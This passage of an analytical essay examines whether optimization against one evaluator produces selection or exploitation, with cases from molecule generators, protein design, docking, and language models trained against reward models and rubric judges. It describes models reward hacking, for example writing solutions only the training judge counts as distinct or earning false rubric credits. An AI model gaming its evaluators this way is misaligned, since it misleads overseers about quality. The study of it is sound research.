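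Explaining why such an outcome is bad is difficult. Steiner first tried to do so with "competent preferences", roughly the wants we can usefully attribute to people when predicting what they will do. He concedes that this approach doesn't easily capture some of the bad behaviour of systems trained on human data. His later answer relies on meta-preferences, people's preferences about how others should interpret them and how to settle conflicts among their wishes. An AI system behaves badly if it interprets people in ways they would object to, or settles those conflicts in ways they dislike. Steiner admits that this is self-referential, because the system must also infer the meta-preferences, but he considers that acceptable.

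He grants that assuming that true values exist works well for most familiar examples of Goodhart's law, in which people were simply wrong about what optimizing a proxy would lead to. For the harder cases, he lists unsolved problems such as how to learn people's meta-preferences and how to compare preferences that belong to different models of the world. He calls these problems "really hard" but not impossible.

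Steiner treats disagreement as a warning. He rejects the idea that a wonderful outcome is hidden among the strange states of the world where interpretations of people's values diverge, and thinks the notion of human preferences breaks down there. There is little reason for such alarm in the normal model, because both evaluators rate X's choice very highly on average. The warning applies better when the evaluators agree on ordinary outputs but disagree about extreme ones. A reader replied to Steiner that staying with familiar cases isn't always possible, because sometimes every option is unfamiliar, especially when people want AI to invent new technologies.

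A realist about value would object that the difference Steiner describes is not a failure, because optimization can go wrong only if there is something for it to get wrong. If neither X's view nor Y's is more correct, Y has no better complaint about X's choice than X would have about Y's. The objection is right that the gap alone doesn't show a failure, because the proof of conclusion A treats the two evaluators alike.

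Judging that optimization has failed may require weaker assumptions about true value than realists often think. Neth asks how much we need to assume to say that maximizing a proxy is harmful. An ordering of states from worse to better is enough to say that it ends in a worse state than the starting point, even if some pairs of states can't be ranked. Saying that it misses the best achievable state requires only that some states are best. Neither claim requires a unique number for the value of each state.

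Agreement among the evaluators can't provide even that ordering. Suppose one output counts as worse than another only if every evaluator gives it a lower score. Then no candidate in the pool can count as better than X's choice, because X gives none of them a higher score. Calling the choice a failure requires a rule that can overrule X, such as a majority vote or a minimum score from every evaluator. A realist could defend such a rule by arguing that it tends to find better outputs. Someone who shares Steiner's view would have to show that the people concerned want to settle their disagreements that way.

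## Selection or exploitation: a dispute in molecule design

When a search raises one evaluator's score more than the others', the cause may be either selection or exploitation. In selection, the search picks from ordinary candidates, and the gap between the scores is what the evaluators' imperfect correlation implies. The normal model describes only selection. In exploitation, the search finds unusual outputs on which the optimized evaluator errs by more than that correlation implies.

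Telling them apart requires knowing how the held-out evaluator scores ordinary candidates. Suppose X gives its choices 2.5 on average, and ordinary candidates with 2.5 from X usually get 2.0 from Y. If Y also gives X's choices 2.0, selection explains the whole gap of 0.5. If Y gives them only 1.2, the gap is 1.3, of which selection explains 0.5 and exploitation the other 0.8:

gap = (X's score − Y's usual score) + (Y's usual score − Y's actual score)

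Chemists who use machine learning to design drugs have disagreed about whether they were seeing selection or exploitation. Keeping the search among familiar candidates can prevent exploitation, but the gap caused by selection will remain until the evaluators agree better about ordinary candidates.

### Three predictors and one search

Drug designers can't synthesize every molecule a computer proposes, so they usually score the molecules first with a statistical predictor. Renz and colleagues (2019), in *On Failure Modes of Molecule Generators and Optimizers*, warned that optimizing such scores can fail in ways that the usual performance metrics miss. One of their experiments is very close to the case of equally credible evaluators. Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto (2022), in *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules*, describe that experiment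 in detail, repeat it and dispute its interpretation.

Renz and colleagues took three sets of molecules from ChEMBL, a public database of measured drug activity, one each for the proteins EGFR, JAK2 and DRD2. They split each set at random into two halves with the same proportion of active molecules, and trained three predictors. The first, which guided the search, was trained on one half. The second was trained on the same half with only the random seed changed, and the third on the other half. Each predictor was a random forest, a collection of decision trees, and scored a molecule by the share of its trees that classified it as active. The predictors had similar accuracy, and chemists usually treat such predictors as interchangeable.

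Three search algorithms then optimized the first predictor's score. One was a genetic algorithm that altered and recombined molecules. Another was a neural network that wrote molecules as strings of text and was repeatedly trained on its own best-scoring results. The third moved a swarm of points through a numerical map of possible molecules. With all three algorithms, the first predictor's score rose while the other two scores lagged well behind and in some cases fell.

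Renz and colleagues concluded that the searches were exploiting biases of the first predictor. They reasoned that if a feature really made molecules active, all three predictors should score it highly. A high score from the first predictor and a low one from the second, which differed only in its seed, would suggest a quirk of the first model, while a low score from the third would suggest a quirk of the training data. The searches also produced molecules that resembled the first half of the data more than the second. Renz and colleagues suggested stopping a search when the held-out scores stop rising, but this requires holding back a large part of the data, which makes the predictor that guides the search less accurate.

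### The gap before any search

Langevin and colleagues objected that this reasoning assumes that when the first predictor gives an ordinary molecule a high score, the other two do as well. Similar overall accuracy doesn't guarantee this, and nobody had checked whether it was true.

They therefore set aside a tenth of each dataset before training any predictor, then scored those molecules with all three predictors, and the gap was already present in the scores. Among the molecules that the first predictor scored highest, its score differed from the third predictor's by about 0.3 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. For EGFR, the top-scoring molecules got between 0.5 and 0.6 from the first predictor and less than 0.2 from the third. Even a search confined to ordinary molecules should therefore not be expected to raise the third predictor's score much above 0.2.

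The difference from the third predictor grew with the first predictor's score, as expected under the normal model, but the difference from the twin did not. The choice of training molecules therefore seems to have mattered more than the random seed. The resemblance to the first half of the data also appeared outside the searches. For EGFR and DRD2, the set-aside molecules in the top 5% by the first predictor's score were much closer to the half on which that predictor had been trained.

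To find out whether these differences could account for the whole gap during a search, Langevin and colleagues devised a test:

1. They divided the range of the first predictor's scores into 25 equal bins and recorded how each held-out predictor scored the set-aside molecules in each bin.
2. At each stage of a search, they noted the first predictor's scores of the molecules it had produced.
3. For each of those scores, they drew ten held-out scores at random from the matching bin. Together, the draws showed what the held-out predictor would be expected to give if the search were finding ordinary molecules.
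4. They calculated a 95% tolerance interval, the range in which 95% of such scores should lie, and checked whether the actual held-out scores fell below it.

The scores did not fall below the interval for either held-out predictor on any of the three datasets. Scores below the interval would have been evidence of exploitation, because they would have meant that the held-out predictors scored the search's molecules lower than ordinary molecules with the same first score.

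The test only compares predictors with one another, so it does not require measuring whether a molecule is active. Langevin and colleagues could therefore enlarge their small held-out set tenfold by adding untested close variants of its molecules. They made these variants by swapping the groups attached to benzene rings, as medicinal chemists commonly do.

### How much exploitation the test could miss

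The result shows that selection could explain the gap, but it is weaker evidence that selection did, because the test would miss a lot of exploitation.

The main difficulty is that the interval is so wide. As Langevin and colleagues describe it, the interval covers 95% of the expected scores of individual molecules, but they compare it with curves that average over the molecules in a run. An average can be much too low and still lie within the range of individual scores. In the normal model with a correlation of 0.8, candidates that get 2.51 from X get 2.01 from Y on average, with a standard deviation of 0.6, so the interval reaches down to about 0.83. Exploitation could more than triple the gap between the X score and the Y average, from 0.50 to 1.68, before the average left the interval. Comparing the average with its own expected value would be a far more sensitive test. With a hundred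 independent molecules, the standard error of the average would be only 0.06, though the real error would be larger because molecules from one search tend to resemble each other.

The datasets were also small, with 842, 667 and 842 molecules, of which 40, 140 and 59 were active. A tenth of the EGFR set is about 84 molecules, including perhaps four active ones, and close variants of them add less information than new molecules would. Few of the set-aside molecules had high scores, and the high-scoring ones matter most for the comparison. If a search finds molecules that score higher than every set-aside molecule, the test has no molecules with similar scores to compare them with.

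Cases where a held-out score fell are harder to explain by selection. If ordinary molecules with higher first scores also tend to get higher held-out scores, selecting on the first score should raise the held-out score, or at worst leave it level. A sustained fall would suggest that the search had reached molecules for which the two scores no longer tend to rise together. A wide tolerance interval can't rule out that possibility.

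Langevin and colleagues are not entirely consistent about how much they have shown. In places they write that the initial disagreement alone explains the behaviour, but they also say that search algorithms may still exploit biases. The second statement fits the evidence better.

Even so, Langevin and colleagues' objection undermines the original inference. Renz and colleagues had not measured the gap among ordinary molecules, so they could not conclude from the lag they observed that the searches were doing anything unusual. Langevin and colleagues also restate the problem in a form very close to the claim about equally credible evaluators. If several predictors perform about equally well in validation but give their highest scores to different molecules, using one of them to guide the search will steer it toward the molecules that predictor scores highest, even without exploitation.

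### Predictors that agreed beforehand

If selection explains the gap, the gap should also shrink when the predictors agree about ordinary molecules. Langevin and colleagues built two tasks to test this.

The first task concerned ALDH1, an enzyme. They paired structurally similar molecules, 18 pairs of active ones and 46 pairs of inactive ones, and split each pair between the two halves of the training data, so that the halves contained nearly the same chemistry. For the second task they returned to JAK2 but used random forests with 200 trees instead of 100 and at least three training molecules at the end of each branch instead of one. The larger minimum makes it harder for a tree to memorize single molecules. On both tasks, the three predictors gave similar scores to set-aside molecules. When the same three algorithms searched for high scores, the held-out scores stayed close to the optimized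 one.

This is what we would expect from selection, but Langevin and colleagues had also changed where the searches began. Renz and colleagues had started theirs from a random sample of ChEMBL, while the searches on the new tasks started from the set-aside molecules, which come from the same source as the predictors' training data. Langevin and colleagues defend the change by arguing that a search that begins far from the training data has a built-in mismatch. That is sensible advice for a chemist, but a search that starts from molecules close to the training data may also have less opportunity for exploitation. Running the new predictors from the old starting point, and the old predictors from the new one, would show how much each change contributed.

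The molecules could also be poor even when the predictors agreed on them. On ALDH1, the text-writing network produced chains of sulphur atoms and repeated tetrazoles (rings containing four nitrogen atoms). Langevin and colleagues call these structures highly unlike drugs, and they found similar ones on JAK2. They conclude that the poor quality of the chemistry and the gap between scores are largely separate problems. In the terms used here, the three predictors shared some errors, which can't be detected from the gap.

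A simulated laboratory avoids one of these difficulties, because it gives every molecule a true value. In *Molecular Assays Simulator to Unravel Predictors Hacking in Goal-Directed Molecular Generations*, Gendreau, Turk and colleagues (2023) used a neural network as the laboratory. They trained predictors on a small sample of its values, then optimized new molecules against those predictors. Many of the selected molecules were false positives, even when the predictors had excellent performance figures. But selection alone can produce false positives, so their number doesn't settle the dispute without a comparison to ordinary molecules with the same predicted scores.

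### Searches that leave familiar territory

The best evidence for exploitation comes from searches that go far from the training data. *Overconfident Oracles* (Surana, Grinsztajn and colleagues, 2024) examined predictors that researchers use to compare methods for designing DNA and proteins. One was trained on about 260,000 DNA sequences, each 50 letters long, from a dataset whose highest measured score was 0.73. It gave scores of 0.78 and 0.86 to sequences made up entirely of A and entirely of T. A search for the predictor's highest scores could easily end on such sequences, which are not ordinary candidates.

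Surana and colleagues also retrained the predictors with five random seeds. For a fluorescent protein, three design methods came first, depending on the seed. For DNA, BootGen came first with all five seeds, although fewer than 30% of its sequences passed a basic check of biological plausibility against the training data. They think BootGen exploits the predictors' unreliability on unfamiliar sequences. If so, the retrained predictors shared the same flaw, and a held-out evaluator that differs only in its seed would not have revealed it. A small gap therefore doesn't prove that a search has avoided exploitation.

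More recent work shows how much distance from the starting molecule can matter. The system in *PairIT* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to improve given molecules. Without a penalty for dissimilarity, it converged on molecules whose properties the predictor overestimated and which had almost nothing in common with the starting ones. Adding the penalty, or rejecting molecules that were too dissimilar, restored the resemblance while keeping predicted activity high. *A data-driven generative strategy to avoid reward hacking in multi-objective molecular design* similarly restricts the search to molecules for which all the predictors are reasonably reliable. With suitable limits, it produced promising molecules that included known inhibitors. These results support Langevin and colleagues' advice about starting populations, but they also suggest why changing those populations could have hidden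 exploitation on the two new tasks.

Training can also make common an output that was previously too rare to see. *Reinforcement Learning on the Discrete Composition Channel of a Crystal Generator* (2026) rewarded a model for proposing crystals with low predicted energy, with no upper limit on the reward. Before training, one version of the model produced no single-element crystals among 1,000 structures that passed the checks for stability and novelty. After training without a safeguard, it produced 104 per 1,000. The paper classifies this as reward hacking and removes it with a penalty. Selecting from a thousand of the untrained model's outputs would probably have missed these crystals. But reinforcement learning is also meant to make rare, excellent outputs common, so the increase counts as exploitation only if the crystals did not deserve their scores.

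### Protein designs and a rough version of the test

Protein designers now often re-score their results with a predictor that wasn't used in the search. *RosettaSearch* (2026) optimizes protein sequences with one structure predictor, RosettaFold3, and re-scores them with another, Chai-1. *Controllable Molecular Generative Foundation Models* (2026) does something similar for small molecules, using alternative predictors trained on the same data. This is good practice, but it doesn't show how much of any gap between the predictors' scores comes from selection unless the same predictors also score unoptimized designs.

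One recent experiment allows at least a rough comparison of this kind. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging generative hallucination and biophysics-informed modeling for unified biomolecular sequence–structure co-design*, designed proteins to bind given target proteins. Their search used Boltz-2, which predicts how molecules fit together and gives a confidence score from 0 to 1. Two similar predictors, AlphaFold2 and Chai-1, then scored the resulting designs. All three predictors also scored designs from RFDiffusion, a generator that does not optimize for any of their scores.

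The first two rows below show the averages Liu and colleagues report for 11 targets. The other two are averages of their figures for the three targets where RFDiffusion's designs scored above 0.65 on Boltz-2, so that both methods have similar Boltz-2 scores.

| Designs | Boltz-2 | AlphaFold2 | Chai-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search using Boltz-2, 11 targets | 0.69 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| RFDiffusion, 11 targets | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
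| Search using Boltz-2, three targets | 0.77 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| RFDiffusion, three targets | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.76 |

The last two rows are a crude version of Langevin and colleagues' test. At about equal Boltz-2 confidence, the held-out predictors scored RFDiffusion's designs at about 0.75 and the search's designs below 0.25. Selection from designs like RFDiffusion's would not produce such a difference, so this looks like exploitation.

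This comparison calls for caution because it covers only three targets, and RFDiffusion's designs are not the pool from which the search was choosing. Each figure is also the best score among several designs, three for the search and ten for RFDiffusion, so the scores in a row may belong to different designs. Taking the best of ten rather than three favors RFDiffusion, though probably not by half a point. The targets were not impossible for the search either. When Liu and colleagues let it use both Boltz-2 and AlphaFold2, the average Chai-1 score of the search's designs over the 11 targets rose from 0.18 to 0.57.

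The same kind of search did much better on another task. Liu and colleagues used Boltz-2 to design short RNA molecules that bind to proteins, and the best designs had an average Boltz-2 score of 0.95. On AlphaFold3, which was not used in the search, the search's designs scored 0.88, higher than those of two competing methods. Guiding a search with a single predictor therefore does not always lead to exploitation, even when the predictor is the same as in the earlier task.

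### Docking and the laboratory

All of these comparisons are between computed scores. Liu and Liu (2026), in *Evaluating AI-Generated Molecules for Drug Discovery*, note that few groups make and test the molecules their models generate. Laboratory results are easier to find for docking, in which a program fits each molecule in a library into a protein's binding site and estimates how tightly it would bind. Docking doesn't invent molecules, so it might seem to involve only selection.

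But a search of a large enough library can find extreme errors without inventing new molecules. Practical Fragments' *Catching virtual cheaters* (2024) describes a study by Brian Shoichet and collaborators, who had docked 1.71 billion molecules against AmpC, a bacterial enzyme that breaks down antibiotics, and had made and tested more than 1,400 of the high scorers. When they re-scored these with a second method, FACTS, most of the active molecules clustered together. Outside the cluster were 268 molecules, 262 of which showed no activity.

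They then tried the method on 128 untested molecules with very high scores. None of the 39 that FACTS marked as outliers worked, while 51 of the other 89 did. In the normal model, the differences between two evaluators' scores form a single bell curve, so two separate groups suggest a different distribution. The library apparently contained a small number of molecules that the docking program enormously overrated, and a search through more than a billion candidates brought them to the top. This resembles the heavy-tailed case, in which the chosen outputs are nearly the most disputed ones.

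A scoring program can also give high scores to a whole type of molecule. *Cache*, a 2025 account of a search for molecules that bind to the protein LRRK2, reports that 6,117 of the 10,000 best-scoring molecules contained a tetrazole. Tetrazoles were less common lower on the list. In the first round, the researchers' group submitted 73 of the 94 tetrazole compounds entered, so the other groups' methods had evidently led them mostly to other types of molecule. The researchers regard the high tetrazole scores as a bias in their scoring function.

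Disagreement with another evaluator is sometimes a weaker sign of error. In the AmpC study, a more elaborate re-scoring method, GBMV, caught at most 24 of the 39 inactive outliers and wrongly flagged nine molecules that bind. *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* compared docking with Boltz-2 and AlphaFold3 on 1,293 high-ranking AmpC molecules, 247 of which were active in laboratory tests. Given one active and one inactive molecule, docking scored the active one higher about 77% of the time, compared with 68% for Boltz-2 and 61% for AlphaFold3. Docking did best even though it was the only one of the three methods used to choose these molecules.

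## Language models optimized against one judge and scored by others

Developers who train a language model against one evaluator's scores can have a second evaluator score the same answers. If the argument is right, the second evaluator's scores should fall behind the first's, and the gap should grow as training continues. Two experiments from 2022 and 2023 tested this with reward models that were nearly equally credible. Three experiments from 2026 used language models as judges. These are closer to current practice but match the argument less well, mainly because most of the held-out judges were better than the judges used in training.

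### Two reward models from two halves of the data

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how the AI company Anthropic trained an early assistant on people's choices between pairs of answers. To test how robust this training was, the researchers split the choices in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. One provided the scores for reinforcement learning, and the other scored the assistant's answers during training but did not affect it. Renz and colleagues' first and third predictors had the same roles in their molecule searches.

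The experiment used models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. In one set of runs, the training reward model had 52 billion parameters, whatever the size of the assistant. In the other, it was the same size as the assistant. Held-out reward models of all seven sizes then scored every assistant. Two reward models of the same size were equally credible, since they differed only in which half of the choices they had learned from. When the sizes differed, the larger one was more credible.

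In every case the two scores agreed closely early in training and later diverged, with the held-out reward model giving the lower score. In the main example, they began to diverge after about 150,000 training samples. Larger reward models were more robust to this optimization than smaller ones. Assistants trained against small reward models eventually scored badly with the 52-billion-parameter reward model, but that result reflects the small models' lower quality as well as their idiosyncrasies.

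Bai and colleagues conclude that the training had started to exploit errors in the training reward model. However, selection alone would also produce a gap in scores. A gap that is a fixed fraction of the improvement is hard to see while the improvement is small, so close agreement at the start doesn't rule out selection. Distinguishing exploitation from selection would require a comparison with ordinary answers, like the one Langevin and colleagues made for molecules.

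Another reason Bai and colleagues call these experiments inconclusive is that both reward models may fail in the same way. Eisenstein and colleagues later made this worry more specific. Both reward models were built from language models pretrained on the same text, which limits how differently they can err, so the gap between their scores may understate the problem.

### Twenty-five nearly equal reward models

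Eisenstein and colleagues measured the effect of pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns from general text. They pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes. The five models at each size differed only in the random seed, which determined a model's starting values and the sample of text it saw. They then turned each language model into five reward models by training it further on people's choices, again changing only the seed. The resulting twenty-five reward models at each size had almost the same accuracy.

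Each reward model then picked the best of up to 64 summaries of a Reddit post, and the others scored its pick. These are the average scores for the largest reward models, which had 3 billion parameters:

| Candidates | Score from the model that chose | Score from models with the same pretraining | Score from models with different pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 1.31 | 1.25 | 1.16 |
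| 4 | 1.78 | 1.66 | 1.51 |
| 16 | 2.45 | 2.26 | 2.02 |
| 64 | 2.88 | 2.63 | 2.35 |

With a single candidate there is nothing to choose, and the three averages are identical because each reward model is used to select in turn. This cancels out differences in leniency, so the gaps in the other rows come from choosing among candidates. For models with different pretraining, the gap grows from 0.15 with two candidates to 0.53 with sixty-four.

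The gap is also a nearly constant share of the improvement. Choosing from sixty-four candidates, rather than taking a single random summary, raises the chooser's score by 2.21 points and the score from models with different pretraining by 1.68 points, or 76% as much. The figure is also 76% with two, four, eight, sixteen and thirty-two candidates. The normal model predicts this for evaluators with a correlation of 0.76, since the held-out score should then rise by 0.76 points for every point gained by the optimized score.

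A different part of the data provides a check on this figure. If two evaluators' scores are normally distributed with correlation ρ, the chance that they prefer the same one of two candidates is

P(same choice) = ½ + arcsin(ρ)/π

In the normal model, a correlation of 0.76 implies that two reward models agree on the better of two summaries 77.5% of the time. Eisenstein and colleagues found 78.1% agreement between reward models with different pretraining. For reward models with the same pretraining, the scores imply a correlation of about 0.90 and 85.6% agreement, compared with 85.9% observed. The normal model therefore fits both the scores and the choices well, using a single correlation for each kind of pair.

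Selection alone can therefore explain almost all of the gap in these best-of-n results. If the reward models sometimes made enormous errors, or if longer searches reached summaries that one of them badly misjudged, the 76% should have fallen as the number of candidates grew. On the other tasks and sizes, the corresponding figure fell only slightly, from 83% to 80% for the smallest reward models judging summaries and from 82% to 81% for the largest ones judging an assistant's answers. The scores also show no sign of a heavy upper tail. Increasing the number of candidates from two to sixty-four multiplied the chooser's gain by 3.5, compared with 4.2 for a normal distribution. However, sixty-four candidates are too few to reveal very rare errors.

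The same-pretraining column lets us divide up the winner's lead over a random summary. With sixty-four candidates, about 76% of the lead appears in the scores of all the reward models. Another 13% appears only in the scores of models that share the chooser's pretraining, and the remaining 11% appears only in the chooser's own scores. So if a developer checks a reward model against another with the same pretraining, the gap between their scores will reveal less than half of the 24% that is not common to all the models. The 76% may also include errors, because all twenty-five reward models learned from the same record of people's choices.

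With sixteen candidates, reward models with different pretraining gave different candidates the highest score 55% to 61% of the time, depending on the task and model size. With sixty-four summaries, the largest models agreed on the best one only 26% of the time, although chance agreement would be under 2%. Even so, the held-out scores of the chosen summaries rose with every increase in the number of candidates.

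From the smallest reward models to the largest, average accuracy on summaries rose from 65.8% to 71.4%. But with sixty-four candidates, the share of the improvement that also appeared in scores from reward models with other pretrainings fell from 80% to 76%. This can happen if the larger models' remaining errors overlap less.

### Falling agreement during training

Eisenstein and colleagues also tracked how much the reward models agreed during reinforcement learning on the summary task. Every 2,000 steps, they had the language model write five summaries of each post and measured the rank correlation between pairs of reward models. This correlation is 1 when two reward models put the five summaries in the same order and averages 0 when their orders are unrelated. It fell during training, especially when the KL penalty was weak, and was lower for pairs with different pretraining. They concluded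 that the trained model becomes highly tuned to one reward model, which tends to increase disagreement between reward models.

The fall in agreement is weaker evidence for that conclusion than it first appears, partly because the averages combine pairs that contain the optimized reward model with pairs that don't. If they cover all twenty-five reward models, only 24 of the 300 pairs (8%) contain the optimized one. Suppose the average correlation fell by 0.1 and the other 276 pairs didn't change. The correlation in those 24 pairs would then have to fall by 1.25 on average, for example from 0.8 to −0.45. It is much more likely that the held-out reward models also came to agree less with one another. The normal model does not predict this, because selecting on one evaluator's score doesn't change how much the others disagree. Separate averages for the two kinds of pair would show whether the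 optimized reward model had become an outlier.

The correlation could also fall because the trained model's summaries vary less in quality. Suppose the shared component of the scores has a variance of 0.8 and each idiosyncratic component has a variance of 0.2, which gives a correlation of 0.8. If training makes all five summaries fairly good and halves the standard deviation of the shared component, that component's variance falls to 0.2 and the correlation to 0.2/0.4, or 0.5. The typical difference between two reward models' scores of the same summary stays the same.

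Bai and colleagues saw something similar with a single reward model. It correctly predicted which of two answers people preferred 74% of the time when the answers came from their original models, 70% when an earlier reward model had helped select the answers, and 67% when the answers came from models repeatedly retrained on fresh feedback. The researchers took this to mean that better answers are harder to tell apart.

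Unfamiliar summaries are another possible cause, since reward models may make larger errors on text unlike anything in their training data. Larger errors would usually increase the difference between two reward models' scores of the same summary, while summaries merely becoming more alike in quality would not change it. A rank correlation can't distinguish the two causes because it uses only the order of the scores.

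There is better evidence that reinforcement learning did more than select among ordinary summaries, but it comes from a held-out evaluator that was not equally credible. Eisenstein and colleagues trained language models against single reward models and scored them with a larger one, which was 79.5% accurate on summaries. With the smallest reward models, weakening the KL penalty at first raised the larger model's average score from −0.97 to −0.40, but weakening it further lowered the score to −1.78. With the 3-billion-parameter reward models, the score rose throughout, from −0.74 to 1.73. Selection from ordinary summaries should not make the held-out score fall below its starting point, so the first result points to exploitation. The comparison also shows how much the quality of the optimized evaluator matters, because the same training procedure and range of penalties caused no such decline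 with the better reward models.

### Counting the ways to solve a problem

In *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) wanted language models to solve mathematics problems in more varied ways. They had a judge sort a set of correct solutions into groups by approach, ignoring differences in wording or notation. The score is the expected number of different approaches among sixteen correct solutions to a problem. It describes a set of answers, while each score in the earlier experiments describes one answer.

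Lee and colleagues trained a language model with 3 billion parameters. During training, a judge based on the open model Qwen3.5 grouped the model's solutions by approach, and each correct solution received a bonus on top of the reward for being correct. The bonus was smaller for solutions in larger groups, so unusual approaches received more than common ones. Lee and colleagues tried three formulas for the bonus, each based on the group size, n. GPT-5.2, a judge not used in training, then scored the trained models using the same definition of an approach.

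| Training | Training judge's score | Held-out judge's score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.03 | 2.30 | −0.27 |
| Correctness only | 1.70 | 1.79 | −0.08 |
| Correctness and a bonus of 1/√n | 1.66 | 1.43 | 0.23 |
| Correctness and a smoothed version of 1/√n | 1.79 | 1.50 | 0.29 |
| Correctness and a bonus of 1/n | 1.71 | 1.49 | 0.22 |

With the 1/√n bonus, the training judge's score fell 18% during training, while the held-out judge's fell 38%. The held-out judge counted more approaches than the training judge before training and fewer afterward, with the order reversing within the first few steps. Lee and colleagues conclude that the language model learned to write solutions that only the training judge counted as different.

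The run that rewarded only correctness is an important comparison because training for correct answers reduces variety by itself. That run moved the two judges' scores 0.19 closer together without a bonus from either judge. The bonuses therefore account for a shift of about 0.30 to 0.37 in the training judge's favour, out of a total of about 0.5 since before training.

Compared with that run, the training judge's score was slightly lower with one bonus formula, about the same with another and 0.08 higher with the third. The held-out judge's score was 0.29 to 0.36 lower with all three. The normal model would not predict this drop, since selection that barely raises the optimized score should barely affect the held-out score. The drop could come from exploitation or from ordinary variation between judges and between training runs.

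The judges' own variation is large. Lee and colleagues checked GPT-5.2 against human labels for 80 pairs of solutions and found 85% agreement, slightly above the 80% agreement between the human annotators. Claude Sonnet 5 also reached 85%, so by that measure the two judges were equally credible. Both scored several language models trained without a judge's bonus. Before training, GPT-5.2 counted 0.17 more approaches than Claude. After a run that rewarded variety in wording, it counted 0.24 fewer, a relative shift of 0.41 even though neither judge was used in the training. That was the largest such shift in four runs, but it is not much smaller than the 0.49 to 0.56 between the training judge and GPT-5.2.

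Variation between training runs adds further uncertainty. When Lee and colleagues repeated the correctness-only training with three random seeds, GPT-5.2's scores had a standard deviation of 0.09. All three bonuses moved the scores in the predicted direction, so chance alone is not a very convincing explanation. But the training judge and GPT-5.2 were not known to be equally credible. Lee and colleagues chose the training judge because a proprietary one would have cost too much to train with, and the 85% agreement with human labels is GPT-5.2's. Having Claude score the same three runs would show whether the training judge had become the outlier.

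### Rubrics with a weak judge and a strong one

A rubric replaces a single overall mark with a list of criteria, such as whether an answer to a medical question mentions a particular warning sign. The judge decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter language model with such rewards on medical and scientific questions. The training judge was GPT-4o-mini, which is cheap and fairly weak, in some runs and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B in others. Three held-out judges from different companies, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, marked the answers with the same rubrics.

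Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues calculated the share of criteria newly credited by the training judge that all three held-out judges rejected. Under the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Under the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. When they repeated the medical runs under the weak judge with language models of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the share again started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

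Some of these rejections would occur without any exploitation. Before training, Mahmoud and colleagues compared each training judge with the majority of the held-out judges on the untrained model's answers. In medicine, the weak judge wrongly credited 10.3% of all criteria and wrongly rejected 6.8%. A later breakdown of the medical results suggests that the untrained model met about 30% of the criteria. If the majority accepted 30%, the weak judge would have credited 33.5%, and about 31% of its credits would have been wrong. The same calculation gives about 15% for the strong judge, the bottom of the range observed during training. This baseline is rough because it covers all credits instead of only new ones and counts rejection by a majority instead of by all three judges. But it suggests that ordinary mistakes could explain most of the strong judge's figures and much of the weak judge's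 starting figure.

The increase under the weak judge could also come from slower genuine progress, so it doesn't prove that the language model is finding the judge's errors faster. Suppose that in one period the model's answers meet 100 new criteria across the test set and the judge gives 60 new false credits, so 37.5% of new credits are wrong. If the answers later meet only 30 new criteria per period and the judge still gives 60 new false credits, the share rises to 67%.

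The rewards are stronger evidence, because the weak judge's reward kept rising while the reward calculated from the held-out judges' verdicts levelled off. Random mistakes would remove about as many credits as they added, so they can't explain a steady rise. Mahmoud and colleagues also tested the medical models on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, using GPT-4.1 as the judge. The model trained under the weak judge reached its best score after 200 steps and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450. The model trained under the strong judge improved until about step 350 and kept nearly all of its gain.

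The weak judge was clearly less credible than the held-out judges, so its results reflect both its lower quality and its own peculiarities. The kinds of mistake it made suggest that quality mattered more. Mahmoud and colleagues classified 53,447 false credits from all four runs. In some cases, the answer met only some of a criterion's several requirements. In others, the judge assumed something that the answer never stated, or accepted a related idea in place of the required one. The weak judge gave about seven times as many false credits as the strong one, but both made these kinds of mistake in nearly the same proportions. If the gap had come mainly from one judge's unusual tastes, one would expect those proportions to differ more.

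The runs with the strong judge are much closer to the case of equal credibility. Mahmoud and colleagues measured how well each judge reproduced medical and scientific experts' marks on a separate set of answers, using a score that gives equal weight to passes and failures. The strong training judge scored 80.2 in medicine and 80.1 in science, while the three held-out judges scored between 79.4 and 81.3. The weak judge scored 76.3 and 74.5. This test used different answers and rubrics from the training runs, so the match in accuracy may not hold exactly in those runs.

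Under the strong judge, the share of new credits that were false held steady at 15% to 28%, which is compatible with conclusion B. In the normal model, a fixed fraction of every improvement in the optimized score is specific to the judge being optimized, so that share should stay level while the total gap between judges grows. The gap would grow less if the judge also withdrew old false credits. Any gap between the rewards from the strong judge and those from the nearly matched held-out judges was small.

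A much larger disagreement appeared when the held-out judges stopped using the rubrics. With the rubrics, the three held-out judges preferred the answers of the medical model trained under the strong judge to the untrained model's on 85.8% of questions, but without them they preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4%. On a scale from 1 to 7, training had raised completeness by 1.07 but lowered factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, and less than 9% penalized errors or unwanted material.

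The same language models produced both sets of verdicts, so the difference must come from the instructions. If a judge with new instructions counts as a new evaluator, then the evaluator that training optimized against was the judge combined with its rubric. Held-out judges with the same rubric share its omissions, so comparing only those judges would have missed most of this disagreement.

### Two curves that separate

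Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, ran a similar experiment with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the held-out judge, though the two were not equally credible because Claude is the stronger judge. They trained language models of up to 8 billion parameters on medical and scientific rubrics, and every 20 steps both judges scored answers to a separate set of questions. Claude costs about twenty times as much as GPT-4o-mini, so they could afford it only for these periodic checks.

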